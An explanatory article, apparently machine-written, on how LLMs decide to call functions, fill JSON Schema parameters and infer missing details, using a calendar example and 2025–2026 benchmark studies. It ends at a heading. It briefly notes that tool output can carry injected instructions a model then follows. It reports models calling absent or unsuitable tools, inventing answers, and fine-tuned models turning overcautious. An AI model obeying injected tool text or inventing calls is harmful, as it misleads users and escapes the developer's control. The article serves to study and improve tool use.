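# Function calling in large language models: deciding to call, filling the parameters, and inferring what the user left unsaid

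## How a function call is made

Function calling, or tool calling, lets a large language model act through other software. A large language model is a program that continues text, so by itself it cannot look up today's weather, refund an order or add an entry to a calendar. The developer of an application therefore writes descriptions of the functions that the application can run, and the model receives them together with the user's message. When one of the functions fits, the model outputs a function call, which is a short structured message with the function's name and the values to run it with. The application, or some other software, then runs the function.

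In February 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta described Toolformer, a model that learned to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into its own text. That June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that the company had trained further to detect when a request needed a function and to write the call in JSON, a plain-text data format that most programming languages can read. Developers still had to build a separate connector for each source of data. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced an open standard meant to replace these connectors with one shared interface. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

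### The loop

In its guide for developers, OpenAI divides the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of functions.
2. The model replies with a call. (It may also just answer in text, and then the loop ends here.)
3. The application runs the function with the values in the call.
4. The application sends a second request, which now includes the function's output.
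5. The model writes its answer to the user, or another call, and in that case the loop goes round again.

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives a small, complete example. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model replies with a call to `get_weather` with the location "San Francisco, CA". The application looks up the weather and sends back "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy" in a second request, and the model turns this into a sentence for the user. The second request also repeats the function definition, the user's question and the model's call, because the model retains nothing from the first request. Each call has an identifier, which the application attaches to the output so that each output can be matched to its call when one reply contains several.

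Some tools, such as web search, can run on the provider's own servers, so the developer gets the results without executing anything. The application executes calls to all other tools, so it can refuse a call or show it to the user first. When OpenAI launched function calling in 2023, it advised developers to ask users for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. In the same announcement, it acknowledged a weakness in step 4, where a tool's output enters the conversation as text. Text from an untrusted source can contain instructions that the model then follows.

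### Definitions and calls as text

The function definitions also reach the model as text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its template in *Define tools*. Its software builds a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that opens with "In this environment you have access to a set of tools". The prompt then gives formatting instructions, the definitions, any system prompt the developer wrote, and the tool configuration, in that order. OpenAI also inserts the definitions into the system message, in a syntax it has trained its models on.

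Developers pay for this text by the token, the unit a model reads and writes, which is a word or a piece of one. Anthropic counts 286 tokens for the prompt that enables tool use on Claude Opus 5.5, before any tool definitions, and 675 on the older Opus 4.7.

The model generates a function call the same way it generates any other text. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software that runs it picks one, and the model continues from there. With Anthropic's models, a program then finds the call in the generated text using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching strings, and gives the application an object with an identifier, a name and an input. OpenAI lets developers stream the arguments as the model writes them.

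The model writes a call from left to right, so it has chosen a function before it reaches the first argument, and it cannot change an argument after writing it. Any reasoning that is to influence the call has to come before it. Some Claude models let a developer force a call, which Anthropic does by writing the start of the model's reply in advance. The model has to continue from there, so it skips its usual reasoning and gives no explanation first. Training makes a well-formed call very likely but does not guarantee one. Strict mode, a provider setting that blocks any token that would break the schema, can provide that guarantee.

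### A calendar function and its schema

Take a calendar assistant with a function named `create_event`. On Monday, 7 December 2026, a user in London types "Put lunch with Priya on Thursday." The definition that the model has in front of it, in Anthropic's layout, is this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Creates one event in the user's calendar and returns its id. Everyone in attendees gets an email invitation at once.",
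  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Short name of the event."
      },
      "start": {
        "type": "string",
        "format": "date-time",
        "description": "Start, with UTC offset, e.g. 2026-03-02T09:00:00+00:00."
      },
      "duration_minutes": {
        "type": "integer",
        "default": 30,
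        "description": "Length of the event in minutes."
      },
      "attendees": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": { "type": "string", "format": "email" },
        "description": "Email addresses of the people to invite."
      },
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Where the event takes place."
      },
      "visibility": {
        "type": "string",
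        "enum": ["private", "public"],
        "description": "Who can see the details. If left out, the calendar's own setting applies."
      }
    },
    "required": ["title", "start"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The six entries under `properties` are the function's parameters, and the values that the model supplies for them are arguments. OpenAI puts the schema under `parameters` instead of `input_schema`, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) puts it under `inputSchema`, but the schema is always written in JSON Schema. This is a notation for describing what a piece of JSON may look like, and a program called a validator can check JSON against such a description. In *JSON Schema*, a draft for an internet standard, Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) sort the notation's keywords into five categories, including assertions, which are tests that the JSON either passes or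 fails, and annotations, which attach information and never cause a failure.

The `type` keyword is an assertion, so a value of the wrong type fails validation. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) allows six basic types (null, boolean, object, array, number and string) plus "integer", which covers any number without a fractional part. If a duration must be an integer, 60 and 60.0 both pass, but "60" in quotation marks fails because it is a string.

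`required` lists the parameters that a call must contain. Without it, every parameter is optional, and even an empty call would be valid. Here, a call needs a title and a start, and may leave out the other four.

The `additionalProperties` keyword governs parameter names that the schema doesn't list. JSON Schema allows these names unless the schema's author sets the keyword to false, which surprises people. If the model writes `duration` instead of `duration_minutes`, setting the keyword to false makes the validator reject the call and expose the error. Otherwise the call passes, and the function may well ignore the unknown name and schedule a one-hour lunch for the default thirty minutes.

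`enum` is a closed list of values. The argument must match one of them exactly, so "Private" fails if the list only has "private".

Setting a parameter to `null` is different from leaving it out. A call can omit `location`, but it fails if `location` is null, because the schema requires a string and null has its own type, according to JSON Schema's *object*. A schema author who wants to accept null has to add it to the permitted types, and for `visibility` to the enum as well, since a value has to satisfy both.

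`default` is the keyword most likely to mislead. It is an annotation, though it looks like an instruction to use 30 when the call gives no duration. According to JSON Schema's *Annotations*, a validator does not use it to fill in missing values; schema authors typically include it to show that leaving the value out means the same as giving the default. The draft by Dusseault and colleagues is stricter and forbids any keyword from modifying the input during evaluation. The code of `create_event` therefore has to supply the 30. If a programmer changes that code to 60 but forgets to update the schema, validation will not detect the mismatch, and the schema given to the model will still list the default as 30 minutes.

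`format` has a similar trap. Wright and colleagues require validators to leave format checking off by default, so an ordinary validator accepts a `start` of "Thursday lunchtime" because it is a string.

The distinction between the two kinds of keyword matters for validation but makes little difference to the model, which receives the whole schema as text, annotations included. A `description` has no effect on validation, yet Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. By that standard, the definition of `create_event` is a little short on detail.

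### What the model has to settle

The user's six words leave a lot unspecified. Deciding whether to call a function is easy here, though it would be harder if the user had asked what people usually do about lunch on a Thursday. Choosing which function to call is harder, because a real assistant would probably also have an `update_event`, and someone might type "put lunch with Priya on Thursday" to move a lunch that is in the calendar for Wednesday.

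The call must then follow the schema and contain the right values. The model has to convert "Thursday" to 10 December 2026, which it can do only if its context contains today's date. It also has to decide whether to set each optional parameter. "With Priya" could mean that Priya should get an invitation, or just that the name belongs in the title. An invitation needs an email address, which the user did not give, and it goes out immediately. The default of thirty minutes is short for a lunch, so perhaps the model should set a longer duration, or perhaps it should keep the default because the user didn't ask for anything else.

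The required parameter `start` is incomplete because the user hasn't given a time. The model can ask for the time or infer it. If the calendar shows that this user's lunches always begin at 12:30, that time is a good inference and asking would be a nuisance. Without such evidence in the context, 12:30 is a guess. The user may also want things they wouldn't think to mention, such as a lunch that doesn't overlap with a meeting.

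### Schema-valid and value-correct

Suppose the calendar does show the habit of lunching at 12:30, and the model writes this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "input": {
    "title": "Lunch with Priya",
    "start": "2026-12-11T12:30:00+00:00"
  }
}
```

The call is schema-valid because it has both required parameters, both are strings, it contains no unknown names, and the date is in the proper format. A call is value-correct when its arguments are what the request and the context call for. This call is not value-correct because it puts the lunch on the wrong day, Friday.

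A better schema would not have caught the mistake. Under the draft by Dusseault and colleagues, a validation keyword may accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input itself, not on any "third factor." The user's sentence and today's date are both third factors, so a validator that follows the draft cannot tell whether Friday is wrong.

A call can also contain the right value and still fail validation. If the user had asked for an hour, a `duration_minutes` of "60" would have the right value but the wrong type. This error is easy to fix because the validator reports it and the application can ask the model to try again. The Friday lunch raises no error, so the user doesn't discover the mistake until Thursday.

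### Four measures

The simplest way to score a function call is exact match. Someone writes a reference call in advance, and the model's call counts as correct if it has the same function name and arguments. This is quick and easy to reproduce, but it can be too strict. A model that titles the event "Lunch (Priya)" fails if the reference title is "Lunch with Priya". A model also fails if it sets `duration_minutes` to 30 and the reference omits it, even though 30 is the default and the two calls create identical events. Some benchmarks are less strict and list several acceptable values for an argument.

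In an end-state check, the tester runs the call on a copy of the calendar and compares the result with how the calendar should look afterwards. The wording of the call doesn't matter, so both versions with thirty minutes now pass. However, the tester has to build a working copy of the software, and the check covers only what the tester thought to compare. If the tester compares the calendar but not the outgoing mail, a model that sent Priya three invitations can still pass.

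The other two measures come from research on what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a request needs a tool. The probe computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$ at some point in the text, where a high score means "yes" and a low one means "no". Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on examples with known answers. If the probe then does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information when it writes the call.

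AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common way to grade such scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting as half. Suppose two requests that need a tool score 0.9 and 0.6, and two that need no tool score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four yes-no pairs are in the right order (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still make many wrong decisions if the threshold for calling a tool is badly set.

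## Deciding whether a tool is needed

"Put lunch with Priya on Thursday" requires a tool, because a text reply can't add an event to a calendar. The need is less clear when a user asks which day Christmas falls on this year, since the model could either count forward from today's date or call a date tool. The call takes time, often costs money, and adds text to the context, which can make the answer worse. So it is worth making only when it raises the chance of a correct answer enough to justify the time and expense.

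### Need and utility

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, give this rule a measurable form. They put each question to a model twice, once with no tool and once with a tool it has to use, and score both answers between 0 and 1. Call the scores on question $x$ $s_{\text{no}}(x)$ and $s_{\text{tool}}(x)$. The model *needs* the tool if $s_{\text{no}}(x)$ falls below a threshold for acceptable quality. The tool's *utility* is the difference between the scores:

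$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{tool}}(x) - s_{\text{no}}(x)$$

Utility can be negative, and it is at most $1 - s_{\text{no}}(x)$ because the maximum score is 1. If a model already answers perfectly without the tool, a call cannot improve its score.

In this invented example, a correct answer is worth 10 cents to the developer and a web search costs 1 cent. The scores are chances of a correct answer, and the threshold for need is 0.8.

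| Question | Without search | With search | Need? | Utility | Value of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which day is Christmas this year? | 0.98 | 0.96 | No | −0.02 | −0.2 cents |
| When did London's Jubilee line open? | 0.90 | 0.95 | No | 0.05 | 0.5 cents |
| Is the café by the office open on Thursday? | 0.20 | 0.85 | Yes | 0.65 | 6.5 cents |
| What does Priya like to eat? | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes | 0 | 0 cents |

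Only the café question justifies a search. Searching for the Jubilee line would help slightly, but not enough to be worth doing. The model does need help with Priya's tastes, but the web has no information about them.

In practice, the model has to decide without either score. Need is easier to estimate than utility because it depends only on the model and the question. To estimate utility, the model would also have to predict the tool's output and whether that output would improve its answer.

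### The same question, different models

Benchmark designers have often labelled each question once, as needing a tool or not, and applied that label to every model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead measures need separately for each model. Each model answered each question ten times without tools, and the researchers counted the tool as needed if any of its answers was wrong.

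The 4,000 arithmetic problems range from one-step additions to multi-digit multiplication. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, needed a calculator for 578 of them. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, needed one for 2,085. On at least 1,507 problems, therefore, one model needed a calculator and the other didn't, so any fixed label for whether the problem requires a calculator would be wrong for one of them.

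The criterion is strict. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time still has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tries. Cheng and colleagues therefore count some calls as missed even though the model could usually have done without them.

### Unneeded and missed calls

Next, Cheng and colleagues gave the models a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, and let the models choose whether to call each tool. The table gives unneeded and missed calls as shares of all questions.

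| Model | Arithmetic, unneeded | Arithmetic, missed | TruthfulQA, unneeded | TruthfulQA, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Qwen3-8B calls the calculator far too often, but on factual questions it skips necessary tool calls more often than it makes unnecessary ones. Instructing it to call tools less would help it with arithmetic but probably hurt its performance on TruthfulQA.

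These are small models, but Wu and colleagues found similar trouble in a much stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They tested it alongside six open-weight models on three web-search tasks and three calculator tasks. One task has 500 items and asks for descriptions of people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. A language model checks the facts in each answer. Four of the seven models scored as follows, with the share of questions on which they called in brackets:

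| Model | No search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and gained nothing on average. It made roughly the right number of calls but often on the wrong questions, wasting some calls and missing useful ones. Wu and colleagues also asked each model, without mentioning any tool, whether it needed help. GPT-5.5 both overreported and underreported its need, and it sometimes said it needed no help and then searched anyway.

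The hindsight column takes the better of two scores for each question, so it would show a gain from luck alone even if the search tool did nothing. GPT-5.5 ran with random sampling, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably noise.

An unneeded call can also make the answer worse. GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the 500 items well on its own, but with search it dropped to a lower score band on 48 of them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found the same effect on school-level maths problems. On problems that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could solve without tools in at least four of eight tries, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5% when it was given tools. On the harder problems, its accuracy rose from 11.9% to 62.9%. Sorting problems by their scores without tools exaggerates both changes a little, since a lucky score tends to fall on a second measurement,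 but luck can hardly account for a drop of eleven points.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the extra text that calls add to the context. That may not fully explain them, because GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on the easier problems even though it averaged only one call per ten problems. Having the tool available may have changed its answers even when it made no call. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites related evidence, including a study in which adding tools increased policy violations under identical prompts.

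Training may be one cause of the extra calls. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded models only for correct final answers, calls rose by as much as 65% during training. Also including the number of calls in the reward cut them by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, and accuracy held up.

### Reading need from activations

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to call tools less often. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested this with a benchmark called When2Tool. It has 18 environments of three kinds: calculations that may be too large to do unaided, facts the model may not have, and procedures with many steps. In a scheduling procedure, for example, the easy task is to check whether two meetings overlap, and the hard task is to find the free slots among ten or more.

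With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For Qwen3-4B, making one fewer call per task lowered accuracy by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped in some cases and failed badly in others. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described the call but never produced a valid one.

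The researchers then trained a linear probe for each model. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one, and fitted the probe to the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Across six models, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. The probes also scored between 0.83 and 0.91 on the medium tasks alone, so they do more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

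Their method for using the probe, Probe&Prefill, works in three steps:

1. The model processes the prompt, as it always does before writing, and the software copies the activations at the last token.
2. The probe turns these into a probability $p$ that the task needs a tool, and the software compares $p$ with a threshold $\tau$.
3. If $p$ is below $\tau$, the software begins the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there, and can still go against the sentence.

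Raising $\tau$ makes the system skip more calls. (The paper gives the opposite direction, which contradicts its own rule.) These are the average changes from the neutral prompt over the six models, with $\tau$ at 0.5:

| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" prompt | −0.06 | −1.0 |
| "Use sparingly" prompt | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| "Use sparingly" prompt, reasoning first | −1.00 | −19.7 |
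| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 |

Probe&Prefill avoids 38% of the calls, about as many as the "use sparingly" prompt, with a fifth of the loss in accuracy. The Llama models only partly followed the opening sentence, so the researchers had to force the format of the reply to control their behavior. The method also requires the model's activations, which developers who use a model through a commercial API normally can't see.

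Cheng and colleagues gave their probe full control over the decision to call a tool. When it predicted that a tool was needed, the software forced the token that starts a call; otherwise, it blocked that token. On new arithmetic problems, the share of Qwen3-8B's decisions that disagreed with its measured need for a tool fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, and on TruthfulQA it fell from 30.5% to 19.9%. Because the probe made every decision, the lower figures are the probe's own error rates, and they don't measure how many more answers were correct.

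Cheng and colleagues base the "knowing-doing gap" in their title on a comparison of two probes, one predicting whether a tool was needed and the other whether the model was about to call one. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. In the late layers at the last token, where the model settles its next word, the two directions were almost at right angles. In most of the wrong decisions, the need probe was right but the model acted against it. They conclude that models recognise the need for a tool and then fail to act on it.

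That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. In arithmetic, as the researchers point out, difficulty is visible in the problem's text, so the probe may be responding to long expressions rather than to anything like a self-assessment. It was also less accurate on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives few clues to difficulty. A builder can use the probe whichever explanation is right.

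Wu and colleagues trained small neural networks on activations to estimate need and utility. The need estimator helped when calls were limited. With searches allowed on only 40% of the questions in the description task, it raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71. But on a set of hard arithmetic word problems, it made Mistral call the tool far more often, and the score dropped from 0.51 to 0.43. The utility estimators were little better than the models' own choices.

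### When no tool fits

Sometimes the model needs a tool but has no suitable one. If the developer gave the calendar assistant no booking function, it can't book a table and should tell the user so. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) presents a test built around such cases, with 3,652 questions and four possible responses to each: answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question, or admit being unable to answer. The response to which the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its choice. Every question depends on live data, a database or something similar, so any direct answer is made up. Many of the unsuitable tools are closely related to the request, such as a function that retrieves student records when the user asks for grades.

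Most of the models called tools too often. On the 258 questions that came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B chose a call 67% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 21% of the time. Models also made calls when the user had left out a required value. Calling too often explains only some of the low scores, though. The Qwen models often made no call but picked a direct answer or a follow-up question when they should have said that they couldn't help.

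Ross and colleagues then trained two small models in different ways. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model correct responses to imitate. Preference training pairs a correct response with a wrong one and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one. In half of the preference pairs, the correct response was a call and the wrong one was a damaged copy of that call, so that the model would not simply learn to avoid calling. The table below shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark. F1 here is a score out of 100 that gives each type of response equal weight.

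| Training | When2Call F1 | Calls when no tool exists | BFCL, correct calls | BFCL, irrelevant tools avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tool-calling data | 31.9 | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| Fine-tuning with When2Call data | 49.4 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Preference training on When2Call data | 52.4 | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning made the model too cautious, and its score fell by almost five points on questions where it should have called a tool. Preference training avoided that loss in the 8B model, though the 4B model's score still dropped from 57.9% to 54.0%. The training and test questions came from the same process, which inflates the trained models' scores on When2Call but affects the BFCL gains less. The untrained models in the study are now old, but the leading models that Zeng and colleagues tested in 2026 still called an irrelevant tool in about 20% of BFCL's cases.

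### Does training for reasoning make this worse?

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to reason makes it more likely to call tools that are absent or unsuitable. For each of 296 tools, they wrote one request to give the model with no tools available and another with only an irrelevant tool available. They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tool-use tasks with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good results. One version had to reason before each call, and the other called tools directly.

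| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong when the tool is absent | Wrong when the tool is unsuitable | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training on maths problems, with no tools anywhere in the data, also raised both error rates.

Reasoning may not be the only cause of the jump to 90.2%. The version that reasoned also learned the task much better, as the rewards show, so it may have picked up a stronger habit of calling tools. The test also encourages calls. When no tools are provided, the requests name the missing tool and ask the model to use it. When the tools provided are unsuitable, the prompt for reasoning models tells them to think and "then conduct function calling".

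Yin and colleagues found much smaller effects when they compared one model with its reasoning mode on and off, which removes the difference in training. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's errors on absent tools rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or four more requests out of 296. Its errors on unsuitable tools rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, but those of the larger Qwen3-32B rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

Other researchers have found the reverse. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026), turning on reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's calls to irrelevant tools from 47.2% to 30.8%, and Qwen3-14B's from 50.8% to 29.2%. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that unneeded calls nearly vanished with reasoning on, while missed calls rose, whatever the prompt style. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes how a model can miss a call by working through a calculation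 in its reasoning, reaching a confident wrong answer and never running the code that would have corrected it.

Comparisons between different models don't settle how reasoning affects tool use. According to *From Proof to Program* (2025), reasoning models ran code on about 50% more problems than other models did, but running code on a maths problem is often sensible. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), it was the model without reasoning that invented tool names. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 58 sources on the wider question of reasoning and factual reliability, and found no matched comparison establishing that an intervention improved reasoning and damaged factual reliability.

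So a reward that never favours declining is a more plausible cause than reasoning itself. Ravikumar (2026) argues this about the maths result in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. A model in maths training earns nothing by declining to answer, so it learns always to produce something, even for requests where it should decline. Ravikumar did not test this interpretation, but it fits what happened when Ross and colleagues rewarded correct refusals. Yin and colleagues also tried preference training, which reduced errors on absent tools from 90.2% to 55.8% but lowered the task reward from 0.45 to 0.34. Instructing the model not to use tools that weren't provided only reduced the errors to 87.5%.

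Calls to tools that don't exist are also easier for an application to catch, because it can compare the name in a call with its list of functions. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a system that lists the valid names in every prompt, answers an unknown name with an error and the valid names, and includes examples of recovery in the training data. With further reinforcement learning, invented calls fell from about 8% to under 1%. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found invented tools mostly where models wrote raw JSON. When an interface enforced the schema, only the weakest open-weight models still invented tools. These checks don't catch a call to a real but unsuitable tool. If the assistant creates a second lunch event when the user wanted to move the first, the call passes because the tool's name is on the list and the arguments may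 be valid.

### What the builder controls

The function's description is the natural place to prevent that mistake. Anthropic advises developers to state when the model should and shouldn't use a tool, and what the tool does not return. OpenAI recommends putting the same guidance in the system prompt. For `create_event`, the description could add: "Use this only for a new event. To move or change an existing event, use `update_event`. Do not use it to answer questions about the calendar." Specific conditions like these seem better than a general warning to call less, because such warnings suppressed many necessary calls in Sun and colleagues' tests, though those tests did not try descriptions of this kind.

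Offering fewer functions also makes the choice simpler. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, but it calls this a soft suggestion, gives no measurements for it, and tells developers to test different numbers on their own application. Anthropic recommends grouping related operations into one tool with an `action` parameter, so the calendar could have a single `manage_event` tool with the actions "create", "update" and "delete". This leaves the model fewer tools to choose between, but it still has to pick the right action. OpenAI also advises combining functions that always run in sequence, which does remove a decision because the code makes the second call.

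An application that needs hundreds of functions can use tool search. The developer defers the rarely used definitions, and the model searches for relevant ones and loads them. OpenAI supports this from GPT-5.4 onwards. Tool search saves tokens and keeps the initial list short, but it adds another way to miss a call, since the model may not search when it should. OpenAI also lets developers group functions into namespaces, such as `crm` or `billing`. The model uses the short description of a namespace to decide what to load, and the longer description of each function to use it properly.

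Finally, the developer can take the decision out of the model's hands with a setting called `tool_choice`:

| Effect | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides (the default when there are tools) | `auto` | `auto` |
| The model must call, but picks the function | `required` | `any` |
| The model must call one named function | `function`, with its name | `tool`, with its name |
| The model cannot call | `none` | `none` |

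OpenAI also has an `allowed_tools` option, which restricts the model to some of the functions without changing the list in the prompt. OpenAI can therefore reuse its stored processing of that list, which is cheaper. A calendar application could use this option to allow only functions that read the calendar until the user gives permission to change anything.

Forcing a call makes sense when it's already clear that a call is right, for instance because the user pressed an "Add to calendar" button. But it also prevents the model from asking for missing details. If the user typed only "lunch with Priya on Thursday", the model has to put some time in `start`, even if it has no basis for one.

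Several of Anthropic's late-2026 models no longer accept forced calls. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error for both `any` and `tool`. Claude Haiku 5.5 still accepts both.

For models that don't accept forced tool calls, Anthropic advises using `auto` with strict mode, and the developer can still ask for a particular tool in the prompt. Strict mode doesn't guarantee that the model makes a call, so applications that relied on forcing now have to handle plain-text replies. Some developers forced calls only to get JSON in a fixed shape, with no function to run. Anthropic directs them to structured outputs, a separate feature that applies a schema to the model's reply.

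## Keeping the call inside the schema

Once the model has decided to call `create_event`, it has to write a call that the application can parse and run. Models commonly get this wrong in six ways. In each example below, the model is trying to schedule the lunch with Priya for 12:30 on Thursday.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Broken JSON (no closing brace) | `create_event {"title": "Lunch", "start": "2026-12-10T12:30:00+00:00"` |
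| Wrong type | `create_event {"title": "Lunch", "start": "2026-12-10T12:30:00+00:00", "duration_minutes": "60"}` |
| Missing required parameter | `create_event {"title": "Lunch"}` |
| Invented parameter | `create_event {"title": "Lunch", "start": "2026-12-10T12:30:00+00:00", "reminder": true}` |
| Value outside the enum | `create_event {"title": "Lunch", "start": "2026-12-10T12:30:00+00:00", "visibility": "team"}` |
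| Function that does not exist | `add_to_calendar {"title": "Lunch", "start": "2026-12-10T12:30:00+00:00"}` |

An application can detect all six before it runs anything. A JSON parser catches the missing brace, a validator catches the four calls whose arguments break the schema, and a comparison with the list of functions catches `add_to_calendar`.

Providers see these errors in their own models. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking function that needs a whole number of passengers, for which Claude might write "2" or "two" instead of 2. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* attributes wrong types to ambiguous schemas, and values outside an enum to strict mode being off or the enum's list being too long. It recommends using strict mode and adding sample inputs to the tool definition.

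### Habits from training

A model may also call functions it remembers from training, regardless of the definitions the developer supplies. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) describes a case found during an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI had reported that the larger model scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, but the public leaderboard listed it at 26%.

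In the leaderboard's logs, the model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although nobody had defined it. OpenAI's own coding software has a tool of that name, and the model tried to use it whenever it edited a file. Mavrin added the tool to the definitions, and the failure disappeared.

To find other habits of this kind, Mavrin gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, with no tool definitions, and recorded what it tried to call. It called `container.exec` in 4.8% of cases and `repo_browser.print_tree` in 3.4%. Asking the model to list its tools worked less well. It named more than 170 tools in the `repo_browser` group, most of them in under 2% of its answers, and it never called some of the tools it named more often, such as `write_file`.

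The habits extended to parameter names. When told to call `open_file`, the model named the file-location parameter `path` in most calls but `file_path` in a quarter of them. All of these calls were syntactically valid JSON.

Mavrin then defined the tools the model seemed to have learned and wrote software that used its native message format. With both changes, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 60.4%, against OpenAI's published 60.7%. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Still, if a model keeps calling the same missing function, it may be easier to define a function with that name than to write a prompt that stops the calls.

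### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how it works:

1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for building every string that the schema allows.
2. Before each new token, it uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens can come next. At the start of a call, an opening brace is allowed. In the middle of a parameter name, it isn't.
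3. It masks all other tokens, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, scaling them up so that they add to 1 again, and picks a token. Then it returns to step 2.

Write $y$ for the text so far, $p(v \mid y)$ for the probability that the model gives to token $v$, and $A(y)$ for the set of allowed tokens. The new probability is

$$q(v \mid y) = \frac{p(v \mid y)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A(y)]}{\sum_{u \in A(y)} p(u \mid y)}$$

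where $\mathbf{1}[v \in A(y)]$ is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the model is about to fill in the value of `visibility`, and every candidate value is a single token. It gives "team" a probability of 0.5, "private" 0.3, "public" 0.1, and various other words the remaining 0.1. The schema allows only "private" and "public". Dividing their probabilities by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.75 for "private" and 0.25 for "public".

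OpenAI uses context-free grammars, which can describe objects nested to any depth. Some other tools use regular expressions or finite-state machines. These work for simple schemas but can't, in general, match the brackets of deeply nested JSON.

### Masking tokens and choosing whole calls

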